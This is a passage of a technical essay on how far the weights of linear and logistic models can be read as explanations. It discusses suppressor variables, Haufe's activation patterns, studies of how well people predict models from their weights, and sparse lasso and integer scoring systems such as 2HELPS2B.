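Haufe and colleagues also construct a case in which the uninformative input gets the larger weight. The average of x₁ differs between two classes and the average of x₂ does not, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. The weight of x₂ is larger partly because x₂ varies much less than x₁. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation gives roughly 1.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. The informative input then has the larger weight, but the weight of x₂ is still far from zero.

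The consequences of misreading the weights depend on how the reader uses them. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses them to decide where to cut, and who might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue that is related to it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who sees the weight on age may wrongly conclude that age affects the disease.

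### Turning weights into patterns

As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues show that a linear backward model can be converted into a forward model. A backward model computes the target from the measurements, as every linear classifier does. A forward model describes how the measurements arise from the signal, and its coefficients, which they call an activation pattern, show how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

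For a model with one output, the conversion amounts to fitting a straight line that predicts each input from the model's output. The slope of the line for input xⱼ is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output) / Var(output)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Since the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, its covariance with xⱼ is the same weighted sum of covariances:

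Cov(xⱼ, output) = w₁Cov(xⱼ, x₁) + w₂Cov(xⱼ, x₂) + … + wₙCov(xⱼ, xₙ)

Doing this for every input is the same as multiplying the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the version for several outputs, which divides by the covariance matrix of the outputs.

In the example with the heartbeat, let s and d be independent with a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) give

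a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first channel only. Researchers still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of brain scans for the same reason.

The correction also removes the differences between the possible sets of weights for the two rulers. If both readings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of almost 1, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give a pattern of about (0.5, 0.5). This is a sensible description of the data, since both rulers measure the length equally well. But the model with weights (2, 0) ignores the second ruler, and its pattern doesn't show this. Someone who needs to know which inputs the model uses therefore still needs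 the original weights. Calculating the corrected weights also requires the data as well as the original weights.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers rarely know which inputs in real data are truly related to the target, so they have built artificial data for which they do know. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023, first released in 2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues used images of 8 by 8 pixels. They placed the signal that separated two classes in the upper and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the classes in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic models on them, some as one-layer neural networks.

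At the highest signal strength the models classified almost perfectly, but their weights made the upper right corner look important, where nothing was related to the class. Haufe's pattern recovered both signal areas and showed nothing in the right half of the image. Wilming and colleagues measured how well each method ranked related pixels above unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Haufe's pattern scored close to 1, while some popular explanation methods levelled off at about 0.6, including one that shuffles the values of a single input and one that fits a small linear model around a single case.

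The ranking of the methods follows partly from how the test defines importance. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target, and in data of this kind the pattern estimates exactly that relationship. The weights would have scored perfectly if the test had measured which pixels the model responds to. The experiment does show that even a nearly perfect classifier can have large weights on irrelevant pixels.

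*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights for two inputs algebraically instead of by simulation. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative input and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation c between the two, the best weight on the suppressor is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight on the informative input. This weight is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily large relative to the informative input's weight, because s₂ can be arbitrarily small. Explanation methods that use only the model mostly reproduce this weight. The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. The derivation assumes that the suppressor is unrelated to the target, which Wilming and colleagues do not expect always to be true in practice.

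Gjølbye and colleagues extended the correction to non-linear models. They fitted a linear model to the network's behaviour near one case, then converted that model's weights into a pattern. On artificial images of simple shapes against a noisy background, their method marked fewer irrelevant pixels than the alternatives. The method needs enough training examples close to the case being explained.

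It is less clear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, point out that Haufe and colleagues' examples have weak signals. They took a resting recording from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain, divided it into imaginary trials of two types, and added an artificial signal to one type. They varied the signal's extent from 2 to all 38 usable electrodes and its strength from 1 to 8 times the noise. Irrelevant electrodes got high weights only when the signal was weak, and they seldom ranked in the top ten.

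The heartbeat example would lead us to expect this. After rescaling to standard deviations, the suppressor's weight in that example is minus the ratio of the disturbance's standard deviation to the signal's. If the disturbance is a tenth as strong as the signal, the weight is only −0.1. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where the signal is. But they estimate that signals in real recordings range from very weak to very strong, and they admit that it is hard to tell which situation a given dataset is in.

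### A theorem about rankings

Many people use weights mainly to rank inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance, such as a weight of larger magnitude. A stable ranking stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and a complete ranking has no ties.

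To prove this, suppose training can produce one model with weights (1.5, 0.5) and another with (0.5, 1.5), as in the ruler example. A complete ranking must put one ruler first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁ first for both models. But x₂ has the larger weight in the second model, so the ranking is not faithful. The only assumption is that training can produce two such models, which Caraker and colleagues argue is unavoidable when the inputs are interchangeable and training involves chance.

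One study retrained models made of many small decision trees with different random seeds and found that the ranking of inputs by importance was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging the importances over 25 or more models, so that interchangeable inputs tie. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn. A bank that uses one particular model needs a description of that model, so it can give up stability and keep a ranking that is faithful and complete.

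The theorem affects linear models less than it affects tree ensembles. Caraker and colleagues list an exception for deterministic procedures that yield a single model. Ordinary linear regression is such a procedure unless one input is an exact combination of others, so training it twice on the same data gives the same weights. The ranking can still flip when the data change, as the earlier step from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.95, −0.05) suggests, which is a problem for anyone who wants a ranking that holds beyond one sample.

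Caraker and colleagues' most extreme result concerns the lasso, the fitting method that sets some weights to exactly zero. They write that it keeps exactly one input from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio between the largest importance and the others is infinite at any positive correlation. This is nearly true at very high correlations. In the example with r₁₂ = 0.99, r₁ = 0.91 and r₂ = 0.90, all but the very weakest lasso penalties remove x₂. If the values of r₁ and r₂ are swapped, the lasso removes x₁ instead. Which of two nearly identical inputs appears in the model therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 between r₁ and r₂.

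However, the claim does not hold for every positive correlation. Take two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, each correlated 0.75 with the target. A lasso penalty of 0.15 gives both a weight of 0.4, so the ratio of the weights is 1. A zero weight in a lasso model may mean that the input is irrelevant or that the model used a close substitute instead, and the weights alone are not enough to determine which.

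### Salih and Wang's charges

Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, make the broadest case against the white-box label. They list eight difficulties, including correlated inputs and the scaling of data, and recommend treating simple models like complex ones when explaining them. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

The weakest argument is that linear models cannot explain a single case. Salih and Wang argue that a weight is an average effect over all the training cases, so it does not show which details in a client's mortgage application led the bank to reject it. But a linear model applies the same weights to everyone, so multiplying a weight by an applicant's input gives exactly what that input adds to the applicant's score. Suppose the earlier model, score = −2 + 1.2a − 0.8b + 0.1c, predicts default. An applicant with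 a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 has a score of −0.1, and a typical applicant with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3 has a score of −2.1. Of the difference of 2, a accounts for 1.2, b for 0.8 and c for nothing.

An input may affect different people differently in reality, while the fitted weight averages over them. The model is then wrong about some applicants, but it is still clear how it treated them. The same answer applies to Salih and Wang's point about curved relationships. In their example, hotel bookings rise with temperature until midsummer heat and then fall. A straight line describes such data badly, but it is still clear that the model is a straight line.

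Another objection is that a logistic model does not show what each input contributes to each class. With two classes, the score for "no" is the score for "yes" with its sign reversed. An input that contributes 2.4 towards "yes" therefore contributes −2.4 towards "no", so the model shows its contribution to both classes.

Salih and Wang's objection about correlated inputs holds. The usual reading of a weight assumes that the other inputs stay constant, but in medical data the inputs often change together. Selecting uncorrelated inputs beforehand would avoid the problem, but Salih and Wang reply that medical researchers usually want to keep every input because each has its own clinical meaning.

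The objection about scaling also holds, at least against comparing weights. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023), a paper on visual methods for building classifiers, describes a cancer model with a weight of 0.3 on tumour size in square millimetres and 0.5 on the percentage by which the tumour has grown. If tumour size is measured in square centimetres instead, its weight must be 30 to give the same predictions, which makes it the larger of the two weights.

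Analysts often avoid this by standardizing, or rescaling every input to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Salih and Wang object that the weights then no longer show the effect of a one-unit change in an input's original units. Anyone who knows the standard deviations can recover that effect. For example, if age has a standard deviation of 12 years, a standardized weight of 0.6 is 0.05 per year. A more lasting drawback is that standardized weights depend on the people in the dataset. If the standard deviation of age is twice as large at another hospital, the same model has twice the standardized weight on age there.

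Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a sum of tumour size, shape and growth has no physical meaning, just as three apples and four oranges make neither seven apples nor seven oranges. But a shop can add apples and oranges on a bill because prices convert both to money, and weights similarly convert each input to points of score. It is fair to ask whether a doctor should base a cancer diagnosis on those points, but that question is more about trust in the model than the meaning of the sum.

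Another objection concerns covariates, factors such as age and sex that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Researchers sometimes subtract their effect from the inputs before training. Salih and Wang say that nobody can then explain how the model would behave for men or women alone. For the model's score, this is true only if readers don't know what was subtracted. Suppose a researcher subtracts 4 units from men's blood pressure and the model gives the adjusted reading a weight of 0.5. This is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on the original reading and −2 on being male.

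The valid parts of the eight objections do not support treating linear models like deep networks. A user of a linear model can undo the scaling and check the correlations with a spreadsheet.

### Right about the model, misleading about the world

The main reply to the critics uses Räz's distinction between understanding a model's function and understanding the world through it. The weights (1, −1) correctly describe the model's function, since the output falls by one if x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays the same. They mislead only a reader who wants to know where the signal is. Haufe's correction changes the weights to show where the signal is, which does not mean the original weights were wrong.

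This reply is enough when the question is how the model responds to a change in one input. Lipton notes that people can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers the ratio of their debts to their limits. Their ability to repay doesn't change, so we can learn little about it from the weight on that ratio. But the weight does show exactly how much lowering the ratio will raise the score, which is what both the applicant and the lender want to know.

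The reply also suffices for finding faults. In the table of rulers, if the second ruler breaks and reads zero, the first model still predicts 20, but the third predicts 50. The third model's weights (5, −3) show this vulnerability. The training data could not have revealed it, because the rulers agreed there, and a corrected pattern would have hidden it. In the study of 8-by-8 images, Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful for debugging, but they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data, because correlated inputs cannot vary independently. That generally holds in normal operation, but not when an instrument breaks or an applicant tries to game a score.

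The reply doesn't help a researcher looking for the cause of a disease, or a patient or borrower who wants to change the real outcome. Following a recommendation to raise an input may change the prediction without changing the chance of illness or default. The reply may not even help someone who wants to judge the model. A doctor who knows that a disease is equally common in both sexes might distrust a model with a weight on sex, although the weight may only correct for a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women.

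Discrimination is the most awkward case, because the same model can accurately be described as correcting a bias and as scoring people differently by group. Haufe and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, in order to remove its effect. Suppose a test overstates the ability of group B by 5 points, and the model subtracts 5 points from everyone in that group. Two applicants with equal ability then get equal scores, and deleting the weight would give the one from group B an advantage of 5 points. But two applicants with equal test results get scores 5 points apart if only one of them is in group B. The weight of −5 shows this difference, but it does not show that the model scores equal ability equally. That requires evidence about how the test treats the two groups, which the model does not contain.

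## Whether people can predict a model from its weights

Lipton and Räz both judge a linear model by whether a person can use its weights to work through the whole calculation or roughly anticipate the result. Experimenters have tested how well people do this by showing them a model and a case and asking what the model will predict. People guess much better with two visible weights than with eight. Even specialists have trouble with logistic weights, and seeing the weights can make people worse at noticing that a prediction is wrong.

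### Two weights or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The participants were members of the public recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers preregistered each experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

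The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Four groups had a model and a fifth had none. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-input model was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The eight-input model had these three numbers plus weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers picked only ones for which both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore saw identical predictions for these apartments, and any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was shown on the screen.

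Participants first practised on ten apartments, for which they saw both the model's prediction and the real price. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The averages below, from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cover the first ten of the twelve, which were ordinary apartments.

| Model on the screen | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
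|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights of a model with two inputs reduced people's error in guessing its predictions by about a third. With eight inputs, people who saw the weights guessed worse than the groups who couldn't see them and had only the practice apartments to learn from.

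Even the best group's guesses were off by $132,000 on average. Anyone willing to multiply and add could have worked out the model's rounded prediction exactly from the formula on the screen, so the error suggests that many people estimated by eye. The eight-input group could also have guessed exactly using only the weights on bathrooms and floor area, because the other six made no difference to the rounded prices of these apartments. But people in that group had no way of knowing this, and the six extra weights doubled the error.

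The researchers had expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one, but found no significant difference ($155,000 against $151,000). Following the model would have made people's estimates more accurate, because its average error on these apartments was about $180,000, lower than that of any group. People with the visible two-input model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely.

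A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. With visible weights, participants' guesses of the model's prediction were off by $12,000 for two inputs and $26,000 for eight. With hidden weights, the errors were $20,000 for two inputs and $22,000 for eight. The difference in confidence did not reappear.

### Visible weights and missed mistakes

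The last two apartments in each test were meant to check whether people would notice a bad prediction. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. The researchers expected people who could see that weight to be better at correcting the price.

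Instead, people with visible weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price in the first experiment than people with hidden weights. The published analysis of variance implies a gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, the gap was about $7,000 on a price of roughly $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

The other misleading prediction was for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The apartment had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. Again, people who could see the model's weights made larger errors in their own estimates than people shown the model with its weights hidden, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

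In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before seeing any model, then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between that prediction and the person's first estimate. Again, people followed the two-input model with visible weights no more than the eight-input model with hidden weights. But this time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors on the trap cases.

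The change has two likely explanations. People who had already priced an apartment themselves may have noticed its odd layout, which they could otherwise have missed on a screen full of numbers. Alternatively, the guessing step in the earlier experiments may have distorted the final estimates. Participants there made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still in view, and those who guessed the prediction best were looking at a number that was much too high.

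The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a warning that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who couldn't. With the warning, the two groups did about equally well on the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). The remaining difference was not significant on an even more unusual apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

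The researchers take this as support for information overload, meaning that the weights distracted participants from the apartment. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention, and two weights and an intercept are not much information. Seeing a price calculated step by step might also make it look better justified, and a warning would help against that too.

The weights hindered members of the public who were busy pricing apartments, but they helped experts who were looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the weights to design apartments that the model would misprice. They saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. They suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first.

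### Logistic models, decision trees and small networks

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared a logistic model, a decision tree and a small neural network with three units per hidden layer. Each participant worked through all three. The models had two, three or five inputs with names like a and b, so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. For the logistic model and the network, they followed a worksheet through each multiplication and addition.

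After finding the model's yes-or-no answer for one case, participants had to say what the answer would be if one input changed. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. This second task directly tests whether people can read off the influence of an input. The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. They analysed answers from the 930 of 1,000 participants who solved a simple addition and said they had really tried.

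| Model | Right on the original case | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic model | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order matches the common view that trees and logistic models are easier to interpret than networks. On the changed case, participants did no better than chance with the network.

But the logistic model's 62% is also unimpressive. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, only about a quarter of participants knew it. The answer is easy to work out from the weights. Suppose the score is 1.5, and an input with a weight of 0.2 falls by 10. The score then falls by 2, to −0.5, and the answer changes from yes to no. Few participants seem to have done this calculation. The worksheet may have made it harder by ending with the sigmoid formula, which isn't needed for a yes-or-no question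 because the sign of the score settles it.

The logistic model's lead over the network was statistically significant for the changed case but not for the original one. A worksheet can guide people through either calculation, but only the logistic model has a single weight to look up when an input changes.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each calculation needed. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks needed that many, so the difficulty could come from the hidden units rather than the number of operations.

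### Weights in units of probability

Slack's participants had to predict only a yes or a no. Predicting a change in probability is harder, because a logistic weight gives the change in the score. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, propose a way round this, which they call a linearised additive model. It replaces the sigmoid with three straight pieces. The probability is 0 for scores below about −2.6 and 1 for scores above 2.6, and in between it rises in a straight line:

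probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2

Nobody has to retrain the model, since the conversion only divides each weight by 5.2 and adjusts the intercept. Dervovic and colleagues prove that no other function made of three straight pieces comes closer to the sigmoid in squared error. The earlier example, score = −2 + 1.2a − 0.8b + 0.1c, becomes

probability = 0.115 + 0.231a − 0.154b + 0.019c

With b at 1 and c at 3, the two versions compare as follows.

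| a | Logistic probability | Linearised probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| 4 | 0.909 | 0.942 |

Each one-unit increase in *a* now adds 0.231 to the probability, whatever the case's starting point, until the probability reaches 1. But the results in this table are off by up to 0.057.

Dervovic and colleagues tested the two versions on AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, the bank JPMorgan. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the practice examples and answered enough of the questions. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the weights of a logistic model with two inputs and of its linearised version, along with both models' outputs for one case. The researchers then changed one input.

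In the direction task, participants said whether each output would rise or fall. They were right somewhat more often with the linearised model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.16 for the difference in success rates. One would expect a small difference, because the sign of the weight gives the direction in both models.

In the magnitude task, participants chose the size of the change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or answered "don't know". The linearised model's advantage was between 0.23 and 0.50. For the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common answer. Yet participants hardly noticed how much better they did with the linearised model. Most said neither model was easier to use, while 13 preferred the linearised model and one preferred the logistic model.

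The sample is small and comes from a single company, but the magnitude result is too large to blame on chance. It is harder to interpret because participants were not told what kind of model the weights belonged to and had to work out from the practice examples what the weights meant. The obvious guess is that a weight is the change in output per unit of input, which is right for the linearised model but wrong for the logistic one. The experiment therefore shows that logistic weights without the formula are not enough for even specialists to predict magnitudes. It is weaker evidence about specialists who have the formula, because they can estimate the effect of a small change as the weight times p(1 − p).

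Dervovic and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when linearised, using eight public datasets about credit and bankruptcy. One measure was the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Linearising lowered this chance by 0.000 for logistic regression and by 0.003 for two more elaborate additive models. Logistic regression could hardly have lost much, because its linearised version keeps cases in the same order except for ties at 0 and 1.

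Calibration suffered a little more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the borrowers it gives a 20% risk of default do default. The average calibration error rose by around 0.005 and the largest by around 0.03. The more serious drawback is that the linearised model turns every risk below 7% into 0% and every risk above 93% into 100%. On one set of loans, this happened to about 80% of the more elaborate models' predictions. A lender who needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk would do better to keep the sigmoid.

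### How many terms, and for which task

The number of inputs is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) instead counts the visual chunks in a chart of the model. A curve counts as one chunk plus one for each peak or dip. A bar that shows a linear weight has its own value, which the researchers set by timing how long people took to read and memorise such charts. They then built models that show a few inputs as curves and others as bars, and leave out the rest.

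Abdul and colleagues conclude from simulations and a study with 398 users that these mixed models can be easier to read without losing accuracy, or more accurate without being harder to read. They reason that a reader can learn more from one curve than from several linear weights. If so, a purely linear model may not be the easiest to read at a given level of accuracy. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 participants how demanding they found plots of such curves with different numbers of peaks and dips.

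In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) had 57 students rate how easy several models were to understand, which is simpler than collecting predictions. The ratings differed little, but the students found a linear model with 14 inputs harder than a model with six input contributions and an unexplained black-box part that made up 10% of the prediction. This suggests that readers dislike long lists enough to accept a small gap in the explanation. But ratings can be a poor guide to performance. Most of the JPMorgan participants saw no difference between two models, even though they had performed very differently with them.

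Being able to predict a model's outputs well may not help people use the model in other ways. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to decide which of two models would predict New York Airbnb prices more accurately. One was trained on New York listings and the other, which was less accurate, on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of the importance of between 1 and 19 inputs. Showing fewer inputs had no detectable effect on their choices (estimated effect 0.02 on the log-odds scale, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

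As a control, some participants saw bars of random length. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for people who saw the weights of a lasso model and 50.9% for those who saw the weights of a ridge model, a linear model whose training shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. The control group should have scored about 50%, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that some people picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. This makes the raw percentages hard to interpret, but they show no sign that seeing the weights helped people recognise the better model. Dinu and colleagues also question whether being able to simulate a model is a good measure of how interpretable it is.

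Slack and colleagues defend simulation as a minimum requirement, using the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a high risk score from a model. The attorney may need to check that the score is correct and argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. Both tasks require predicting the model's output. A court deciding whether to buy the model would need to know how often it is wrong, which requires results from past cases as well as the weights.

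## What sparsity adds in a one-layer model

In the apartment-price experiments, people predicted a model's output much better from two visible weights than from eight. Sparse training methods similarly shorten a model by setting most of its weights to exactly zero. The reader then has fewer numbers to read and knows for certain that the inputs the model leaves out don't affect its output.

### What a zero weight guarantees

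If an input's weight is zero, changing that input while the others stay fixed never changes the output. This is true for every case and every value of the input, whether the output is the score, the probability or the yes-or-no decision.

A small weight gives no such guarantee, because the input it multiplies can be large. A weight of 0.001 on annual income in dollars adds 50 to the score of someone who earns $50,000. Changing the units can also make a small weight large, as with tumour size earlier, but a weight of zero stays zero in any units.

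A zero weight also shows that an input can never change the decision, which can otherwise be hard to establish. In the earlier classifier with weights of 4, 6, 10 and 1, the last input could never change the decision either, but finding this out meant checking every total that the other three could produce. A hospital using the model also doesn't have to measure an input whose weight is zero, and an error in recording it does no harm.

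The guarantee covers only the input as the model receives it. Many models have several inputs for one fact, such as "aged 45 or over" and "aged 60 or over", and a zero weight on the first does not make age irrelevant if the second has a nonzero weight. If sex has a zero weight, changing only the recorded sex does not change the score, but men and women may still get different scores on average because their other inputs differ.

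### How the lasso produces zeros

Ordinary training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero, because chance gives nearly every input some slight relationship with the target. The statistician Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method that does. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise

½ × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

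The second term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually try several values of λ and keep one that gives a model that predicts well on data left out of training. For a logistic model, they replace the squared error with a measure of error suited to probabilities.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the inputs are uncorrelated and each is scaled so that its squares add up to 1 over the training cases. Each weight then has its own separate solution. If b is the weight that training would give without a penalty, the lasso weight is the w that minimises ½(w − b)² + λ|w|, which is

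w = b − λ if b is greater than λ
w = 0 if b is between −λ and λ
w = b + λ if b is less than −λ

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every weight towards zero by λ, and any weight that would cross zero stops there. Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, compare it with two other penalties. One is λ times the sum of the squared weights, as in ridge regression. The other is a fixed charge of λ for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. With λ = 0.5, the three penalties have these effects on four weights:

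| Weight without a penalty | Lasso | Squared penalty | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The squared penalty divides every weight by 1 + 2λ, which is 2 here, so it shrinks weights but never makes a nonzero weight zero. The fixed penalty on each nonzero weight removes every weight whose absolute value is below √(2λ), which is 1 here, and leaves the others unchanged.

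The third weight shows why the lasso and the squared penalty differ. Raising it from zero to 0.01 reduces half the squared error by about 0.004. The lasso penalty adds 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, which is more than that reduction, so the weight is better left at zero. The squared penalty adds only 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.00005. Because a squared penalty is so small close to zero, any input that can reduce the error gets at least a little weight.

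Tibshirani points out that when there are three or more inputs with at least moderate correlation between them, a lasso weight can have the opposite sign from the weight fitted without a penalty. Several sets of lasso weights may also fit the same data equally well, but Tibshirani and Wasserman show that no input can have a positive weight in one set and a negative weight in another.

The choice of units also affects which weights the lasso sets to zero, although a weight that is zero after training stays zero if the units are then changed. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its weight a thousand times smaller. The penalty on that weight shrinks by the same factor, so the lasso is less likely to remove the input. Analysts therefore usually standardize the inputs first, as Tibshirani did.

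### Direct limits and whole-number scorecards

An analyst can also limit the number of inputs directly, for example by asking for the best model with at most five. This avoids shrinking the weights, but the search is difficult because there are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and more than 8 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. Tibshirani and Wasserman cite later work which found that even the best subset predicts well only when the signal is very strong compared with the noise.

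Scoring systems also require the weights to be small whole numbers, so that a person can add them up without a calculator. Doctors have used such systems for decades. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) describes how people made the older ones. For SAPS II, a score for patients in intensive care, the designers multiplied the weights of a logistic model by 10 and rounded them. For others, a panel of physicians agreed on the points.

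Rounding weights to integers can distort the relative influence of the inputs. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lasso model whose weights begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first input now has the same weight as the next two, and the fourth drops out although its weight was more than half the third's. Multiplying all the weights by a constant before rounding helps, but the analyst then has to find a good constant.

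Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by searching among whole-number weights from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, also produces a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no other scorecard within the same limits fits the training data better. Researchers used it to build 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Most of its items describe patterns in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, in *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*, lists the items:

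| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A pattern with a frequency above two cycles per second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 1 |
| Additional rhythmic, sharp or fast activity | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

According to QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, the risk of a seizure within 72 hours is 5% for a total of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and over 95% for 6 or 7. A logistic model whose score is the number of points minus 3 gives these probabilities, so each point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Since there are only eight possible totals, a doctor can look up the risk in a short table without using the sigmoid or log-odds. For example, a patient with a history of seizures and brief rhythmic discharges has 3 points and a risk of 50%. Without the discharges, the same patient would have 1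 point and a risk of 12%.

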